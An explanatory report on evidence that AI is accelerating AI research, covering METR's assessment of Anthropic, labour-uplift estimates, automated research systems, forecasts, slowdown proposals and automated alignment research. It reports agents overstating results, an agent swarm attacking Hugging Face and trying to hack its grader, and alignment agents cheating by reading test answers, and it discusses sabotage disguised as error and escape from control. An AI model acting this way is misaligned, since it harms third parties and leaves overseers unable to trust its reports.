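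Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and an unchanged pace otherwise. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. METR also saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from one indicator in it that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In the public version, Anthropic had said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of research.

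METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, for example, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. This fits an April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic had likewise credited the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research.

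Its staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding either. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.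 It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

The finding covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder for public models. For now, AI at Anthropic mostly helps people. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's view that AI working fully autonomously can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

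### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts this labour uplift at perhaps tenfold, meaning that each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and coding in one day. That is worth more than having ten times the staff. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

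Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If each normally supplies half the growth, and total growth doubles while compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast. If software normally supplies two thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three. This step of the argument is sound if doubled growth on AECI means doubled growth in effective compute, although Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models, in which algorithms dominate, suggests the lower half of the range.

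METR's 80% guess shifts the estimate in the same direction. If compute and software contribute equally, then without AI the overall pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, and software would have improved 1.4 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have raised the speed of software progress from 1.4 to 3 times the old rate, a factor of about 2.1.

To account for the need for experiments, Cotra uses the square-root case, which weights labour and experiment compute equally. Doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. That gives an uplift of 4 to 9, or about 4.6 with the adjustment for METR's guess. Greenblatt's slightly higher weight on labour would lower the range to about 3.5 to 7.4.

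Nobody has a good measurement of these weights, but Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, under which extra labour could never have had so large an effect. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, so whether progress could sustain itself on fixed compute remains open.

Cotra's last step raises the uplift from 4–9 to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers then need ever more help to keep up the new pace. The reasoning is right, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If software efficiency normally triples each year, r (the returns to research) is 1, and AI has doubled the speed of software progress for six months, then efficiency is 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, and further gains are 1.7 times as hard to find. Keeping the doubled pace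 then requires about 3.5 times the old research output, which takes a twelvefold labour uplift. After a full year, it takes a 36-fold uplift. Davidson, however, thinks some of the recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for instance through reinforcement learning, and in that case researchers needed less help.

Cotra observes that a tenfold uplift is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, where they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Developers judged their own speed so badly in 2025 that the polls add almost no support for the tenfold figure. If AI did cause most of a doubling, the labour uplift is probably well above twofold, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish fourfold from tenfold.

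### Systems that do research on their own

AI systems work best without human help when a computer can score every attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the clearest example. A person supplies a starting program and a test that scores any version of it. Language models from the Gemini family propose changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps a varied set of good ones to build on in the next round.

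AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Anyone can check that the new method works. AlphaEvolve also found a faster version of a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the model's total training time by 1%. This was a very small improvement by an AI system to the training of its own successor.

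By 2026 a single programmer could run a similar system. In March, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. In about two days it found some 20 improvements, which together cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. People still choose the score that both systems try to improve, and for much of AI research nobody knows a good score in advance.

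Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tried to automate the research process from idea to paper. Its AI Scientist, from 2024, generates ideas, searches the literature to check whether they are new, edits code that people have supplied, runs the experiments and writes a paper. A language model then reviews the paper. The second version, from 2025, does not need the starting code and can explore several lines of experiment at once.

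Sakana submitted three of the second version's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One, which reported that a proposed training method had not helped, scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed. The score was an achievement for a machine, but people had picked the three papers from a larger batch, and workshops accept far more papers than the main conference does. Sakana judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

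### Can agents invent a better training method?

Later agents are much better at engineering, but that has not been enough for them to do open-ended research successfully. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

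Epoch AI then ran a more exact test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models already knew about the method, which made the test easier for them, but still did not fully match it.

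This is a demanding comparison, because a published method is one of the ideas that worked, and many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to come up with anything as good. The comparison also covers only one invention, and the models might have done better on another. But an automated researcher would have to produce such ideas regularly, and a company relying on its reports would have to know when they were wrong.

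These failures are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic. If agents save a day or two on every experiment, researchers can test many more of their own ideas, even if the agents never have a good one themselves.

Agents also fall short on more ordinary research work. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and held them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top scorers in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A later round tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. None of the six met the standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

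## How soon might full automation come, and what safeguards would it need?

The *AI 2027* forecasters now expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Few laws cover AI systems that a company uses only internally, so safeguards depend largely on each developer's choices. Some researchers hope AI can do much of the safety work too, but people would have to check that work before trusting the systems that produced it.

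### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress relative to people working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Assist researchers, mainly with code | 1.5 times |
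| January 2027 | Nearly match top experts at research engineering, with weaker judgement about what to try | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Outdo the best human coders | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Outdo the best human researchers | About 50 times |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, but progress is only four times as fast because coding is just one part of research and experiments still need compute. Progress becomes 50 times as fast once AI also has better research judgement than people. By the end of the year, AI is far beyond human ability.

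Critics focused on the forecast date of the superhuman coder. Part of that forecast extrapolated METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and in the faster version each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times therefore add up to ten times the first. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the projected task length becomes infinite in under four years, however short it was at the start. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the forecast therefore barely depended on how capable current AI was, and that the curve fitted past progress poorly.

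The forecasters now accept some of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what task length, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder, and that disagreements about the shape of the curve can lead to vastly different dates.

In December 2025 the group released a new model that predicted full coding automation about three years later than the old one had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By August 2026 their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

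Their simplest method shows how sensitive these dates are to the inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. If engineers were already four times as fast and the gain doubled every three and a half months, closer to what Anthropic's staff reported, the date would be about a year earlier.

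METR's November assessment then changed the group's minds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7 figure covers all progress, while the figures in the table cover only algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to produce a 1.7-fold overall speed-up.

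All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give AI a 35–65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If progress continues at its recent rate without accelerating further, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from reported labour uplift instead gives mid-2028. In the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027.

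The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic and some on its staff's estimates of their own speed. The full model had also given the November speed-up a very low probability. Discarding the runs that failed to predict it does not fix whatever was wrong with the model, and the forecasters were not sure what that was. METR would not be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, and a speed-up that small would remove much of the reason for the new dates.

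### Erdil's slower forecast

In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He had explained his reasons in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), when he did not expect AI to be able to do all remote work until around 2045.

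One reason is the shortage of compute for experiments, which Erdil thinks would soon stop the software loop. Another is that the advances of the past decade came while developers were increasing their training compute severalfold each year, and they will run short of chips, electricity or money if they try to continue. Erdil also thinks people are too impressed by AI's success at things humans find hard, such as advanced mathematics. AI has been much slower to learn the common sense and persistence that ordinary workers bring to long, messy projects, and each missing ability may take years to develop.

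Evidence since then has weakened the first two reasons. Davidson argues that METR's result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, and Kaplan disclosed that some Claude models advanced the frontier without especially large training runs. The argument about messy work has held up better, since METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks and no model has yet met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. But even Erdil's forecast gives a one-in-five chance of an explosion within little more than two years, which is a short time to build safeguards.

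### What company leaders say

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He was also concerned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

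He proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company, in its October share filing, makes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. This gives Anthropic good reason to want limits that also bind its competitors.

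On 30 November, Amodei went somewhat further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

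If training a new model takes about three months, as Forethought estimates, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 15%, while a 90-day wait would roughly double it. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the previous model could keep working during the wait.

OpenAI wants to automate AI research by 2028 but admits it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common and thinks no company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. Pachocki wants auditors and governments to enforce the safety policies that companies now adopt voluntarily. He also says the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defensive AI, which Kahn considers circular.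 OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face attack, but limits on the pace of development are supposed to take effect before something goes wrong.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded less sure that AI would ever be able to improve itself without people involved. Speaking alongside Amodei at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said this remained to be seen. He expected it to be easier in coding and mathematics than in sciences that require physical experiments.

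### Models the public has not seen

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. As Brinsa points out, a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only about the previous generation. Faster research makes this worse. If progress doubles in speed and models are released six months after internal use begins, the public will be unaware of as much progress as used to take a year.

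Rules that apply at a model's release come too late to govern automated AI research. Before then, agents with access to a company's code and computers can do damage there, and a foreign government could steal the model. Developers can monitor their internal agents only imperfectly, and Pachocki says one of the main methods, reading the reasoning that models write out, is becoming less reliable.

California has gone furthest in regulating internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally, and to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. But the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer, according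 to Kaplan. A company that improves its AI mainly through better algorithms could therefore have a leading model that falls outside the definition.

Most of the European Union AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that a company places on the market, and the Act exempts earlier research and development. But the accompanying voluntary code of practice asks companies to assess the most capable models throughout their development. In the United States, federal legislation has largely stalled (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

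Companies could tell the public more without waiting for a law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has published its own figures for all three. Such figures would help outsiders notice progress accelerating before a new model appears, if someone independent could check them.

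### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two main conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities advancing twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. Second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, which excludes a doubling that comes mostly from extra staff or compute. The trend must also look likely to lead to still more acceleration. Separately, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost would meet the threshold.

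In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the doubling refers to capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The company would have crossed a threshold based on productivity much earlier, because labour uplift is larger than the speed-up it produces.

The February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It found its own later tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field, more convincing. METR also faulted the report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

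By August, the main question was whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for models as of 15 July. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic denied a doubling in the public report, but wrote in the private version, which Brinsa quotes, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

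In a securities filing on 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 9 November, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in another securities filing, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Cotra, going by METR's public findings, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

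Acting on expectations makes sense because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time it appears in benchmark scores. But outsiders can't check those expectations, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, and the company remains free to decide how fast to go. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Zinner describes plans to record all critical development work, use AI to look for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems, and systematically test whether models are aligned. The policy recommends stricter measures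 for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Automating alignment research

If AI makes capabilities research much faster, human safety researchers will fall behind unless it also speeds up their work. OpenAI planned for this in July 2023, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would study how to make AI follow human intentions. People would first check that the system was safe, then run it at large scale to work out how to align more capable successors. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then and aimed to solve the problem in four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and Leike said the team had struggled to get compute.

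Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives perhaps the best evidence so far on whether the idea can work. The experiment addressed how a weak supervisor can train a stronger student, a problem people will face if AI surpasses them. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and taught a larger one with imperfect labels. A score of 0 meant the larger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

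Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, about 800 hours in total, using a shared forum for findings and a server that scored their attempts. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

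The agents also found ways to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and had the student choose it, bypassing the teacher. Another ran code against tests to read off the right answers.

People noticed in this case, but the main objection to automated alignment research is that they might not notice when it matters more. A system trying to mislead its developers could disguise sabotage as an honest mistake, or produce a safety method that passes every test and fails only when failure would benefit the system.

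Leike replies that checking research is generally easier than doing it. Reviewers can rerun an experiment, test a method on problems the agents have never seen, or deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the proposed method catches it. The Anthropic experiment offers some support for this, since the new tasks exposed the method's weakness at coding. Leike also argues that the first automated researchers need not be smarter than people, so people could study them closely before relying on them to align anything more capable.

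Checking is much harder when a good result is difficult to define. Developers can measure how well a student model learns, but they can't safely test what a very capable AI would do in a situation where it could escape their control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. That reason would no longer apply by the time AI could do all the research itself.
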